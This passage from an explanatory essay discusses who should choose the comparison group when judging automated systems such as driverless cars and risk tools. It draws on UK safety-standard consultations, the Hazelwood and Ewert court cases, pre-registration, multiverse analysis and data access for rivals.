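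Local government may see the evidence differently. The department cites Waymo's results in American cities to show that current driverless cars do well, although the draft itself calls for comparable locations. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) expresses doubt that those results will carry over to London's complex roads. The national government grants permits for driverless passenger services, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. City officials know their streets better than a ministry does, but they also have other interests to protect, including the city's buses and its private hire drivers, who told the Assembly's transport committee that they feared for their livelihoods.

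The standard is not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The statement was still a draft when MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles on 25 November (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final version before ministers can authorise any vehicle under the Act. In December 2025 a minister said that full implementation was on track for the second half of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Driverless Vehicles*, 2025).

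### Asking the people affected

People who share the road with driverless cars bear the risk, and they know things that aren't in crash records, such as whether they feel safe walking through their village. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants wanted the government to set the standard and were wary of letting developers set their own or assess themselves.

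Participants disagreed about what "careful and competent" meant. In one group, some people thought it should describe the best 5% of drivers, while another participant thought that half of all drivers already qualified. Most participants who drove believed that most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. A panel of mostly drivers might therefore choose a different benchmark from a panel of pedestrians.

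The share of participants who considered the "careful and competent" standard a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The organisers had shown them a chart that placed careful and competent drivers well above average, and acknowledge that this may have produced more support than the phrase alone would have. The participants were not a representative sample, so these percentages cannot be applied to the whole country. But the change suggests that whoever explains the options to a public panel can influence its choice.

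### What courts can settle

Cheng wanted judges to choose between the two classes the parties propose, because each side in court has a reason to expose the weaknesses of the other's comparison. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a choice in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government had accused a school district in suburban St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. In the first two school years after the relevant law began to cover public employers, 15 of the 405 teachers the district hired were Black (3.7%).

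The trial judge compared the district's teachers with its pupils, about 2% of whom were Black, and ruled for the district. An appeal court compared them with teachers in the surrounding county and the city of St. Louis, 15.4% of whom were Black, and ruled for the government. The district replied that the city did not belong in the comparison, because the city's schools were trying to keep their staff half Black. In the county alone, 5.7% of teachers were Black.

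If hiring had ignored race, the district would on average have hired about 62 Black teachers by the government's figure and 23 by its own. The Supreme Court measured the shortfalls in standard deviations, here the typical size of a chance difference. It treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to doubt that hiring ignored race. The shortfall was more than six by the government's figure and less than two by the district's.

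The Supreme Court rejected the comparison with pupils but did not decide whether the comparison should include the city's teachers. It sent the case back to the trial judge with five questions, including whether the city had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood, and to what extent the city's Black teachers would have preferred to work in districts like Hazelwood. The answers would help to show who had been available for the district to hire.

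The judges also allowed for a figure between the two. One not much above 5.7% would have damaged the district's case, since the shortfall reaches two standard deviations at about 6.1% and three at about 7.7%. Roughly a third of the teachers the district hired in one of those years had been living in the city, so at least some of the city's teachers very likely belonged in the comparison. Justice John Paul Stevens thought this evidence was enough to include the city and dissented from the decision to send the case back.

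Judges depend on the evidence and arguments that the parties bring. Hazelwood called a single witness and offered no evidence on pay or commuting. At trial it argued for an area even wider than the government's, but it later asked the Supreme Court to leave out the city. Stevens had no expert testimony on the gap between 23 and 15, so he cited a calculation by one of his law clerks that chance would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. Four years after the government sued, the courts had still not settled which comparison to use.

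A court can also require someone else to investigate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that the Canadian prison service used to assess prisoners' psychology and their risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because it had known for years of concerns that the tools might be inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners and kept using them without checking. The court did not find that the tools were inaccurate for these prisoners, but it said the service would, at a minimum, have to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous people.

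This remedy suits a court, since the prison service had the records and the judges did not have to choose a reference class. But it relies on an organisation that has already neglected the question for years. In 2022 Canada's auditor general reported that the service was still placing Indigenous prisoners in high-security prisons more often than other prisoners, using a rating scale that was not one of the tools Ewert had challenged. The difference in placement is a good reason to check the scale, though it does not prove that the scale is wrong.

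### Independent bodies

Of the 84 people in the British workshops, 35 said they would trust independent certification or audits more than any other evidence that a driverless car was safe. Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. An independent body can employ statisticians and apply the same method to every company, but it may lack data or authority. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, and the American Thoracic Society could endorse a lung equation but could not make laboratories use it.

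Independence is also a matter of degree. The insurers that fund IIHS save money when there are fewer crashes. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to accept the comparisons their clients prefer. A regulator could reduce this problem by appointing the auditors and paying them from a fee charged to all developers, but the auditors would then have a reason to please the regulator.

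### Fixing the comparison in advance

A rule could require whoever chooses the comparison group to do so before seeing the results. In advance registration, researchers publish a dated plan that names the cases, comparison group and outcome they will use. Suppose an AI is no better than doctors, and each of ten comparisons has a 5% chance of making it look better by luck. If the comparisons were independent, a developer that chose after seeing the results would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of finding at least one that favoured the AI. Naming one comparison in advance would cut that chance to 5%. Real comparisons overlap, so registration would usually reduce the chance by less than this.

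Medicine offers some evidence that registration matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 on large American trials aimed at preventing or treating heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because treatments and the standard of ordinary care also changed.

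For AI systems already in use, Lin and colleagues propose a broader plan, which they call an evaluation contract. Before interpreting the data, evaluators would state which ability they want to measure, which events count, how much the system was used when those events could have happened, and who or what the system is compared with. The contract would also cover where the system operates and how the data were collected. In Tesla's case, such a contract would have shown that airbag crashes were being compared with crashes that left a vehicle needing a tow.

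Registration works only if somebody compares the plan with the published result. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. A developer could also run a private pilot, see which comparison makes its system look good, and then register that one. This is a particular danger with old records, which the developer may have studied for years.

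A fixed plan can also be wrong. A hospital might promise to compare severe cases with other severe cases, then discover that nurses had recorded severity only after the AI gave its advice. The hospital should be able to change its method, but it should also publish the original analysis and explain the change.

### Reporting every reasonable comparison

Analysts can also avoid relying on a single choice by reporting the result under every combination of reasonable choices. Sara Steegen and colleagues named this approach multiverse analysis in 2016. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a related method called specification-curve analysis.

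The analyst first lists each decision, such as which cases to include, along with the options that someone could reasonably defend. The analyst then combines the options in every possible way, discards combinations that make no sense and calculates a result for each of the rest. To make a specification curve, the analyst plots the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each, so readers can see which decisions affect the verdict.

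The last step is to test whether chance could explain the whole set of results. For the hospital's AI, the analyst could shuffle the records of who followed its advice, recalculate every comparison, and repeat this a thousand times. If only ten shuffles gave a set of results as favourable as the real one, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The test does not detect confounding, however, so if every comparison left out severity, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

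The *Hazelwood* figures form a small multiverse because they depend on three decisions: whether to include the city, whether to count all teachers or only new ones, and which school year to use. The table gives the shortfall of Black teachers in standard deviations for all eight combinations.

| Teachers counted | City and county (15.4%) | County only (5.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, 1972–73 | 12.9 | 6.1 |
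| All staff, 1973–74 | 13.2 | 5.9 |
| New teachers, 1972–73 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| New teachers, 1973–74 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

Every combination shows fewer Black teachers than expected, and six of the eight shortfalls are larger than three standard deviations. The choice of area affects the verdict only if the court counts new teachers. But the figures for new teachers are the most relevant to the case, because many of the other teachers joined before the law applied to the district.

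The eight results should not be counted as votes, because they use many of the same teachers and so are not eight separate pieces of evidence. The tally also depends on which comparisons the analyst includes. If a court allowed only comparisons of new teachers, two of four shortfalls would exceed two standard deviations. Stevens noted that some other districts in the county had staffs that were 10% Black, which suggests a third option for the comparison area. Adding it to the full table would make the tally ten of twelve.

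Someone therefore still has to decide which comparisons are reasonable. A developer could surround one unfavourable comparison with dozens of favourable ones that differ only in trivial ways, and a critic could do the opposite. It would help to require a stated reason for each comparison and to let opponents add comparisons of their own. Another approach is to ask separate teams to choose. In a study that Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published in 2018, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams were all making honest attempts to answer the same question, so the variation gives some idea of how much reasonable analysts can disagree.

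The range of results is usually more informative than the tally. If even the least favourable reasonable comparison supports a system, people can stop arguing about which comparison to use. If the verdict changes from one comparison to another, they can use the curve to find which decision changes it and focus their discussion there.

### Giving rivals the data

People who dispute a comparison can test it properly only if they can calculate another one. In their letter, Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies report how many vehicles they operate, what types of road they use, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. An outsider could then adjust Tesla's figures for the mix of roads without relying on a sample of 28 cars, as Goodall had to.

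Access to data can also expose critics' mistakes. ProPublica published the records behind its COMPAS investigation, which allowed another researcher to find the mistake in its two-year dataset.

Data access also has limits, because companies may have trade secrets to protect and removing names from medical records does not always hide who the patients are. In the example of the 400 patients, only ten had a severe illness, had no second illness, and were treated by doctors deciding alone. A neighbour might recognise one of them from her age and treatment date. A hospital could let approved researchers analyse the records on its own computers instead of releasing them, but it would then have to decide whom to approve.

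Sometimes the data needed for the best comparison do not exist. In *Hazelwood*, the best comparison might have been between the teachers the district hired and the people who had applied, but the two sides disagreed about whether the records showed how many applicants were Black. In the 1960s, the district had stopped using application forms that asked for a person's race.

Rivals who have the data may also search for the comparison that suits them, so they should have to publish their methods too. Open records mainly help people who can afford to analyse them. A competing car company can hire statisticians, but a defendant with a high risk score probably cannot, and may have only a few days before the bail hearing.
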